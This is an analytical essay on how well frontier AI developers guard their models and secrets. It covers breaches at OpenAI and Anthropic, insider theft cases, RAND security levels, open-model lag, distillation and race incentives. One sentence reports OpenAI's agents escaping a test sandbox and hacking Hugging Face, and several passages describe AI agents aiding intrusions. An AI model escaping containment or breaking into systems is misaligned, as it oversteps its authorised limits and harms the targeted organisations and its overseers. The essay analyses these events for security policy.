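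Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It has had a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, since October 2024, and it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. Both steps came well after the first warnings, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI's leaders weighed security in 2022 or 2023.

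### The 2023 intrusion and the memo

In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its newest model. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. If both accounts are right, the breach was limited, but every employee had access to the stolen details.

The public first learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They told neither the public nor the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

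Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people told Reuters that it described his fear that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. After the break-in, he shared it with some members of the board. The memo shows that at least some board members had a written warning about a state attacker in 2023, but it isn't evidence that China had taken anything.

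OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He has said the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI has denied. His dispute with the company makes him a less than ideal witness to its motives, but his word is not the only evidence that the memo exists.

### A code store that most engineers could read

The five people told Reuters that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could also see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single large repository. It also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

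OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo excludes some of its code and the critical details of its models, such as the weights. One of the five sources agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. That makes the source more credible, since someone who only wanted to damage OpenAI would have had no reason to mention it.

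In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's monorepo, which holds its internal code. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they started from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum and, with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, reached the code in less than 72 hours. They broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts on the way. To prove they had access, they proposed one harmless change to a documentation file, and then they stopped.

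Hacktron says it did not read OpenAI's source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private data about the repository and of code changes, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carried a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had resolved the problems. The researchers had not tested how much further they could go, but believed that employees' accounts might also have given them access to Slack and email.

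Hacktron had an interest in making the breach sound serious, because a famous victim helps a security startup win customers. But OpenAI confirmed that the flaws existed, and the work took three people only three days, or nine person-days in total. RAND assumes that even an OC2 attacker, a professional looking for easy targets, has several weeks. RAND drew up its classes in 2024, before AI models could do much of a hacker's work, so the headcounts in them may now understate what a small group can achieve.

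How much Hacktron could have taken depends on what the monorepo holds. People familiar with OpenAI's architecture told *The Wall Street Journal* it is a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets, but OpenAI told Reuters the monorepo does not contain critical details of the models. Both could be partly right, because a repository could leave out the newest training recipe and still contain hundreds of smaller improvements. Neither side thinks the weights are there.

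The shared repository is the best evidence in the Reuters report that OpenAI passed over a practical precaution. On RAND's scale for algorithmic insights, letting a researcher open any team's files fits ISL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. ISL2 removes that access, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a minimal burden. However, Plumb points out that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a codebase, so splitting one slows research, and coding agents make that effect larger. If OpenAI had already moved its most valuable methods elsewhere, restricting access to the rest may not have been worth the trouble.

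The risk also grew without anyone deciding to accept more of it. The monorepo's density and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, Reuters notes, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An arrangement that was tolerable in 2022 could be reckless in 2026, and it would be hard to tell whether a company had missed the change or had noticed it and preferred speed.

Three of Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed-off environments, in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and not every change got a security check. OpenAI says that it now conducts regular reviews, but that does not address the complaint about earlier years. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from such a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though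 Reuters does not attribute the escape to a missing review.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic

Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. Cathedral Systems, a security company, took part in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers tried to break in for a few days and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through business software from other suppliers in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

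| | Cathedral's access, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, Slack messages, contact details of some customers and partners, basic account records |
| Not reached, according to Anthropic | Model weights, source code, customers' conversations with Claude |

The Slack messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which relayed a *Washington Post* article. Anthropic describes the affected systems as a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

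Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Cathedral profits if people believe that AI companies are easy to rob. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting service, founded it only months before the break-in. Inc. Russia reports that investors value it at $1.4 billion and that three federal agencies have recently hired it for security work. On 2 November, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences. Anthropic had the opposite interest, because it was about to sell shares to the public. Both companies accept that Cathedral got in quickly through suppliers and reached internal records,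 so those facts are the safest to rely on.

An unnamed official in the Trump administration concluded that if a new company could do this, Chinese services would have little difficulty. That goes too far if the official meant stealing a model, since Cathedral took none of the further steps that lead to the weights. But a spy could use the records to learn who works on what, who earns less than a colleague and who is looking for another job, and so whom to try to recruit.

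Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He told *The Washington Post* that connecting outside applications to company systems is an acute problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic also had a gap in how it dealt with suppliers and could have done better. RAND's experts had rated attacks through suppliers as likely to work even for criminal groups.

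The breach is good evidence that Anthropic's business systems and chat were poorly secured. It is also slight evidence that the company's own software was better secured, since Cathedral's researchers had attacked that software for days without success. The breach does not show why the gap existed.

### Sensitive talk on ordinary software

Slack was involved in both OpenAI's 2023 breach and Anthropic's 2026 breach. In September 2026, a developer publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина. Cathedral's October 2026 report at least partly supported the complaint.

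A developer could move its most sensitive discussions to a closed system for much less than the price of an isolated data centre, but doing so would have drawbacks. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. The field grew out of universities, where researchers talk about their work. Open chat therefore shows companies accepting a security risk for the sake of research. Whether this is a mistake is harder to judge, because outsiders do not know how many good ideas a company would lose by closing its channels.

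### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-proven theft of AI secrets happened at Google, a much older and larger company. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages of confidential information to benefit China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

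When it extended the charges, the Justice Department said that Google had hired Ding in 2019 and that he began taking the material in about May 2022. The charges describe seven categories of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The secrets do not include model weights, but they help a thief build the machines for training his own models. The department's first charges, in March 2024, alleged that Ding was also secretly working for two companies based in China while still at Google.

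According to the original indictment, Ding copied more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google started asking questions only in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files. It discovered the earlier copying at the end of that month, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. By then, the theft had gone unnoticed for about 19 months. The indictment also alleges that a colleague had used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at his American office while he was in China.

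The verdict shows that an insider could take valuable AI secrets from Google, one of the most experienced technology companies, for more than a year. It does not prove that Chinese intelligence sent him, because under American law a thief commits economic espionage if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A state's recruit with better training would presumably have been harder to catch.

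Google's slow discovery is evidence of weak monitoring in 2022 and 2023. Nothing in the case suggests that Google considered better monitoring and rejected it to save research time.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan's case is much less settled. He has pleaded not guilty, has not stood trial, and is presumed innocent.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had installed the recorder about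 two days before staff found it. Executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room. Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there, but office cameras recorded him nearby on several dates.

The complaint also alleges that he entered the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. On the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder, as CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

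#### The alleged Saudi ties

In an October court memorandum, prosecutors said that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. He agreed but wanted to wait until he had received his OpenAI shares. He was arrested three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His wife and baby flew the next day, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought.

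In November, prosecutors said that Alfozan, a former OpenAI employee, had often been in touch with several people connected to the Saudi government. UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities* reports their claims that he used AI to transcribe recordings, sorted the transcripts by date and uploaded some files to Dropbox. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

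That same month, however, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Judge Alex Tse, who had kept him in jail in October, released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Tse said the case currently involved "no spy story".

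Prosecutors had opposed his release, arguing that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They said at the hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Having trade-secret material does not prove he stole it, especially as he was an engineer who needed some of it for his job. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

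#### What OpenAI caught and missed

For now, the case is evidence of an insider threat, not a state operation. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to find out how to build it. If the allegations are true, the recorder itself does not point to a professional intelligence service.

The case shows both strengths and weaknesses in OpenAI's security. Staff found the device within about two days, and OpenAI says it traced it to a specific employee with the help of its own models. But if dozens of recordings of meetings really date from September, as prosecutors claim, someone had been recording at OpenAI for longer than two days. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the recorder was planted. A camera is cheap and would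 not have slowed research. Hackers could have used a camera inside the room to watch executives, but one outside the door would have avoided that problem.

Prosecutors also say that Alfozan asked an AI tool that OpenAI provided for its staff about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives. According to a court filing cited by Reuters, he used such a tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. RAND's researchers had warned that assistants with broad access can undo compartmentalisation. An engineer does not normally need a minister's meeting schedule, and a tool that enforced compartmentalisation would not have given it to him.

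Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised by the discovery of the recorder. But the case is weak evidence that OpenAI preferred speed to security. The obvious precautions, such as a camera and narrower access to executives' calendars, would have taken almost none of researchers' time, so OpenAI is unlikely to have left them out to save it.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

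The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The breaches of 2026 have not added a confirmed case. OpenAI saw no sign that Alfozan had taken weights, Hacktron reached a repository that is not thought to hold them, and Anthropic says that Cathedral did not come close to reaching them.

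Weights have also leaked from copies that developers had handed out. In March 2023, someone posted the first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sending it to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. These leaks are weak evidence of how well companies guard the copies they keep.

How reassuring the lack of a known theft is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Let p be the chance that someone has stolen frontier weights, as judged before looking at the public record, and d the chance that a theft would have become known by now. If no theft is known, the chance that one has happened anyway is

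p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that, before considering the record, the chance that a theft has occurred is 20 percent. If a theft would have a 90 percent chance of becoming known, the lack of a known theft lowers the chance that one has occurred to about 2 percent. If a theft would have only a 25 percent chance of becoming known, the chance that one has occurred is still about 16 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why two reasonable people can draw such different conclusions from the same record.

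A theft by criminals would probably become public, because they would want to sell the model, publish it or demand a ransom, and any of these could expose them. A state could run the model in secret for years, and many of RAND's experts said that such attacks rarely become public. The lack of known thefts is therefore decent evidence that no criminal has stolen frontier weights, but poor evidence that no state has.

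Detection in the known cases was uneven. Google took about 19 months to discover what Ding was doing. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity, but Cathedral had no need to hide as carefully as a spy would. Hacktron contacted OpenAI, and neither Mint nor Reuters reports that OpenAI had noticed the intrusion before then. Theft of an algorithmic insight is even harder to notice than theft of weights, and a company may never find out that a rival has the insight.

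### The security level companies have reached

No independent inspector appears to have published a security level (SL) for any frontier developer. Outside estimates come from interviews, past employment and published policies. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is another kind of estimate. It depicts the leading American company in early 2026 as still at SL2, working hard towards SL3 and far from able to defend itself against states.

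| Source | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" by someone who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 |
| Nevo and colleagues | May 2024 | Eight urgent measures not yet fully in place | Interviews, including 14 with senior staff at frontier companies |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SL2 in early 2026 | A forecast about a fictional company |
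| AI Lab Watch | Before February 2026 | OpenAI's "High" standard at SL2 or slightly better | OpenAI's published policy |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | July 2026 | Many ISL1 and ISL2 measures probably in place at most developers | RAND's study with 20 experts |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. All of them use RAND's scale or one modelled on it, and they come from a small community whose members read one another's work. Two of the five are more than two years old. Since then, developers have hired many security staff, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. However, RAND published a step-by-step guide to SL3 in August 2026, which suggests it did not think most developers had reached that level.

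The 2026 break-ins mostly involved code, chat and business records, whereas the SL scale measures how well a developer protects its model weights. A developer could protect its weights at SL3 and its discussions at a much lower level, as Anthropic may do. Hacktron and Cathedral therefore lower the estimated security of algorithmic insights at OpenAI and Anthropic more than that of weights.

None of these sources puts any developer at SL4, the level meant to stop the standard operations of leading states. Consistent with this, no frontier developer has unconditionally committed to keeping out a foreign intelligence service. It is reasonable to conclude that in late 2026 a capable state that made a serious effort would have had a good chance of breaching most of them. The size of that chance is much less certain, because nobody outside the companies has published a test of their defences around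 the weights.

### Did companies choose speed?

A break-in shows that a weakness existed, but outsiders rarely see the budgets, emails and meetings that would explain it. The best evidence would be a record of a company's leaders considering a specific precaution, estimating the delay it would cause and rejecting it for that reason. No such record from OpenAI has become public. The five people who spoke to Reuters described what employees concluded from their talks with management, and some of those employees may have mistaken slowness or disagreement for indifference.

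The clearest admission comes from Anthropic, where Karnofsky defended dropping a promise that might have forced the company to pause alone until it could keep state attackers out. By dropping it, Anthropic knowingly put its competitive position ahead of security against states in at least one case. This doesn't settle whether the decision was right, because a pause would hold a company back far more than moving sensitive conversations off Slack.

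#### Insiders as witnesses

Much of what the public knows comes from former employees of these companies and from people who talk to journalists anonymously. They know things that no outsider could. Some of them also have a grievance or a cause, and people who were satisfied with security have little reason to call a reporter, so five critics at a company with thousands of employees do not show what most employees think. But former employees who still hold shares may lose money when they damage the company's reputation, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

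Their knowledge also goes out of date. DePue left OpenAI in April 2026, four months before it moved so many engineers to security, and Ladish had been away from Anthropic for more than a year when he gave his estimate. Reuters does not say how many of its five sources still worked at OpenAI. Their concrete statements deserve more trust than their judgements of motive, because concrete statements can be checked by others. Hacktron's break-in confirmed that the monorepo existed and that an employee's account could be used to reach it, but there is no comparable check on what OpenAI's executives thought about the race with Google.

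#### Unpublished budgets

No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting its models, which would be some guide to its priorities. Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI invests heavily but gave no amount. Anthropic came closest in an earlier policy, where it planned for an estimated 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In 2021, Google promised to spend more than $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, but this included help for other organisations and did not single out AI models. American securities rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risks, but not to disclose what they spend on reducing them.

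A published security budget would still need careful reading. Some of the money would go to protecting customers' data and stopping fraud, which require a large budget on their own at a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. The figure would also leave out any research time that the developer had refused to give up for security.

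## Could present security spending be about right?

Developers don't publish their security budgets, so nobody can show directly that they spend too little, and there are serious arguments that they don't. Companies may already have enough reason to guard their models, or the most capable states may be able to break in however much companies spend. Stealing a model may gain a thief little if freely available ones are only months behind it. Strong security might also do harm by making an AI race more attractive or delaying useful research.

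### What a trillion-dollar company already has to lose

Much of the value of a company such as Anthropic depends on models that a thief could copy, so the company has a reason to protect them even without outside pressure.

Developers' response to distillation illustrates this commercial motive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic built software to recognise such campaigns, tightened its checks on the types of account the distillers had abused, and shared technical evidence with other developers. In the same month, OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek's efforts to "free-ride" on American developers, according to Computer Weekly's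 *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Both companies had a commercial reason to act because the distillers sell competing products.

An intelligence service may have nothing to sell. The table gives a rough judgement of who would lose from different kinds of theft.

| Thief | Likely use of the model | Loss to the developer | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
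| Commercial rival | Sells a cheaper product | Large | Small, and customers may gain |
| Criminal group | Sells it, publishes it or demands a ransom | Large, because the theft becomes known | Large if the model is dangerous |
| State that helps its own companies | Passes the weights to a domestic developer | Large, but slow to appear and hard to trace | Moderate to large |
| State acting in secret | Espionage, cyberattacks, weapons research | Small unless someone discovers the theft | Large |

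The motive no longer applies in the last row, because a theft that stays secret may cost the company nothing. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

The company is also worth more than a thief could take by stealing its model weights, because most of its value depends on its staff, computing power and customers, and on models it has not trained yet.

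Investors do not seem very worried that states will steal AI models. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why anyone would pay to develop very powerful AI if several governments could steal the result at once. It says that states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest developers, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion when the post appeared. One possible explanation is that a state's secret copy doesn't stop the developer from serving its customers, so investors need not fear it much. Investors may also have trusted the developers' defences or ignored the question. If the first explanation is right, shareholders will not press a company very hard to keep states out.

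Developers probably have enough private incentive to pay for good defences against criminals and commercial rivals. Some of those defences also hinder states, since a spy has to get past the same monitoring and access rules. But that incentive isn't enough to justify the extra cost of stopping an intelligence service that would use the model in secret, and the claim of underinvestment is mainly about that extra cost.

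### Brundage and the "security doomers"

If companies could not keep states out, they would be right not to spend money trying, even if their incentives to do so are also too weak. Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from a capable state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth the effort.

In an essay from early 2025, Brundage considers the doomers' view reasonable. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Iran took great care to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet malware. The attack reportedly cost around $1 billion.

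Some of the usual security measures could also destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. Brundage argues that American developers depend on too many foreign citizens to require a security clearance for everyone, and that their research needs open conversation in a way that maintaining an old nuclear weapon does not. He thinks no company could accept a 50 percent slowdown, or rules that drove its researchers to a competitor.

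#### Why weights are the better target

His answer is to protect fewer things. He suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can carry one in her head and pass it on in a sentence or two. Nobody can do that with model weights. Someone who wrote down one number per second would need about 32,000 years to copy a model with a trillion of them. (Brundage says hundreds of thousands of years, which would fit a model about ten times as large.)

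Very few people need direct access to the model weights, so a data centre can confine them and let only questions in and answers out. Stolen methods are useless without chips, and Brundage thinks the most important factor in the end is who has the most capable weights.

He compares this with the secret keys behind secure websites. A few organisations vouch for the identity of websites, each using a private key that could be worth billions to a thief. They routinely keep these keys safe even though billions of people rely on them. The example shows that heavy use and strong security can go together, but keys are easier to protect than model weights. A key is small enough to sit in a sealed device, and in 2024 RAND found no equivalent device for weights. Normal use of a key also reveals practically nothing about it, whereas a model's answers can be used to train a rival's model.

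Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them. This standard is sensible against a state with plenty of chips and engineers, because it would train its own model if theft cost more. But the standard becomes harder to meet as training gets more expensive. If a comparable model cost $5 billion to train, a theft would have to cost more than that, while RAND's strongest class of attacker has up to $1 billion for one operation. A state that cannot buy enough chips might pay more than the cost of training, since it has no cheaper alternative.

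#### Can't or won't

Security spending can be worthwhile even if a determined state would probably still succeed. Suppose a theft would cost society $200 billion and a defence lowers the chance of it from 80 to 70 percent. The theft is still likely, but the defence reduces the expected loss by $20 billion. Anyone who argues that such spending is futile needs to show that it would not reduce the chance of theft, or that it would cost more than the reduction is worth.

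Whether a company is at fault depends on why it lacks a defence. In 2024 no developer was able to reach SL5, because some of the equipment did not exist. A developer that could isolate its research network, but doesn't because it would lose its place in the market, is unwilling rather than unable, even if most people in its position would decide the same. Brundage describes developers as being in this second position. He says they are gradually doing the most they think they can afford, but that it will not be enough to keep sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expects soon. A developer that leaves out a cheap precaution cannot excuse itself by claiming either that it was unable to act or that acting would have lost it its place in the market.

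A company may also be unable to secure its models because it was unwilling to invest earlier. If it says in 2029 that the hardware for SL5 doesn't exist, it may be telling the truth, but it could have helped pay for that hardware in 2024. Brundage doesn't blame companies alone, because a company that pays for security research gets only part of the benefit. He wants governments and other developers to share the cost. He also admits that nobody knows how cheap strong weight security could become.

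The claim that defense is futile is a good argument against trying to keep every idea from every state. It is a much weaker argument against protecting model weights, which a company can confine and which would give a state a working model immediately. Some attacks would still succeed, but a state can mount only a few top-priority operations, and RAND designed SL4 to stop most of a state's other operations.

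### If a free model is only months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. If one of these open models is nearly as good as the best closed models, a thief, even a state, would gain little by stealing a closed model instead of downloading the open one. The closed model's developer would then have little reason to prevent the theft.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability, which is more relevant to the harm a thief could do. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from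 June, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In simulated attacks on company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it ran fewer of those simulations.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organisation's findings, has an older general estimate and a newer one for hacking.

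| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models can already do real damage, so an attacker who wants that ability doesn't have to steal anything. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were published but not yet distributed, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

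#### Why the lag understates the prize

All these figures measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach today's best model. Stealing that model saves a follower this time, which could be longer than the backward-looking gap if the newest models owe their strength to a method or an amount of computing power that followers lack. AISI similarly cautions that its figures do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

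The tests may also make open models look better than they are. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. That correction may not apply to Epoch AI's index, but if it did, the four-month gap would become almost eight months. All the comparisons also start from a closed model's release, and a thief inside the company could take the model before then.

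The size of the American lead over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, depends heavily on the test. Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, and takes this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested cyber capabilities directly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results roughly reflect the capabilities that a thief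 would get but ordinary customers would not.

A lead of a few months can also be worth a lot of money. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model although open ones are far cheaper, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

#### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival that can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers has less need to steal the weights. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic had attributed about 45 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, the largest share to Alibaba. SCSP, an American think tank, stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation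 attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations.

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says it makes their work much faster and cheaper. The advisory gets some details wrong. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but this error is a reason for caution about their stronger claims.

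How much distillation helps is uncertain. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, though the company could not measure them precisely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates, from several small pieces of evidence, that distillation might let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese companies are at roughly a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In one experiment the paper cites, DeepSeek's R1 answered 71.5 percent of difficult science questions correctly. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1's answers reached 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion reached only 33.8 percent.

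Stolen weights would give a rival several things that distillation does not:

- The thief has the complete model at once. Epoch AI thinks a distiller probably also needs large-scale training by trial and error to match the original's reasoning.
- The thief can take models the developer has not released, or offers only to selected customers.
- The developer can't cut the thief off, though it can close a distiller's accounts. This difference is shrinking, because distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models.
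- The thief gets the abilities that safeguards keep from customers.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses the last of these to explain why Kimi K3 was good at most things but poor at writing exploits. The US government accuses Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot's training data would have contained few answers to them. This is the outlet's interpretation, and GLM-5.2 is evidence against it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was relatively strong in hacking, where it matched a model from February 2026, compared with one from December 2025 overall. Its developer, Z.AI, is also on the agencies' list of distillers, and distillation should have helped least with hacking.

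If The Decoder is right, distillation makes underinvestment in weight security worse. Rivals can already use it to get much of what customers pay for, so securing the weights protects less of a developer's revenue than it used to. But the weights would still contain the dangerous abilities, and other people would bear most of the harm if someone stole the weights.

#### What happens if the gap widens

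Suppose, with invented figures, that stealing a model lets a state do an extra $2 billion of damage each month until the date it would have caught up anyway. If catching up takes four months, the theft costs society $8 billion. The $5 billion security package from the earlier example, which cut the risk of theft from 50 to 10 percent, would save $3.2 billion on average, so a company that refused it would not be underinvesting. If catching up takes 12 months, the theft costs $24 billion and the package saves $9.6 billion on average, so refusing it would be a mistake from society's point of view.

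The result changes if a spy stays inside the company, because he can take each new model as it appears. The extra damage then continues at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, even if the gap never grows beyond four months.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and sees reasons it could grow. American companies are building huge data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. The leading developers can also use more of the best AI to speed up their research. Smuggled or rented chips could narrow the gap, and Epoch AI is less sure about the longer run. But strong security requires buildings, chips and vetting that take years to prepare, so developers have to decide on it now, based on the gap they expect in 2028 or 2029.

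A short lead also weakens the argument that defence is futile, because delaying a thief is much easier than keeping him out for good. If open models stay four months behind, a defence that delays him by four months leaves him with a model hardly better than one he could download. The small gap is therefore a fair reason to spend less on protecting a model that open ones will soon match, but not to put off preparing for models they may not match.

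### Would better security encourage a race?

*Hot Take* questions whether stronger security is good at all, and begins with two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, no company or government could profit from training one, and few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built very powerful AI might dominate everyone else, so there would be a huge incentive to build it first. Each improvement in security moves the world a little from the first case towards the second.

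The argument can be written as a short calculation. Let W be what a country gains if it wins the race and keeps the model to itself, and L what the loser gets in that case. With probability q, the loser steals the model, and then both get the same amount, S. The winner can expect (1 − q)W + qS and the loser (1 − q)L + qS. The difference between them is the incentive to race:

(1 − q)(W − L)

If W is 100 and L is 0, the incentive is 20 when the chance of theft is 80 percent. If security cuts that chance to 20 percent, the incentive rises to 80. This makes winning more attractive and losing more frightening, so both countries may spend more and test less.

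The calculation assumes that the racers judge the risk of theft accurately and respond to it, but there is little sign that they do. Investors were spending tens of billions of dollars when, according to the post, states could almost certainly have stolen the results. If investors already behaved as though theft did not matter, making it rarer would not make them much keener to invest. Governments might respond differently, because they often want the most powerful AI for the advantage it would give them over other governments, which theft would remove.

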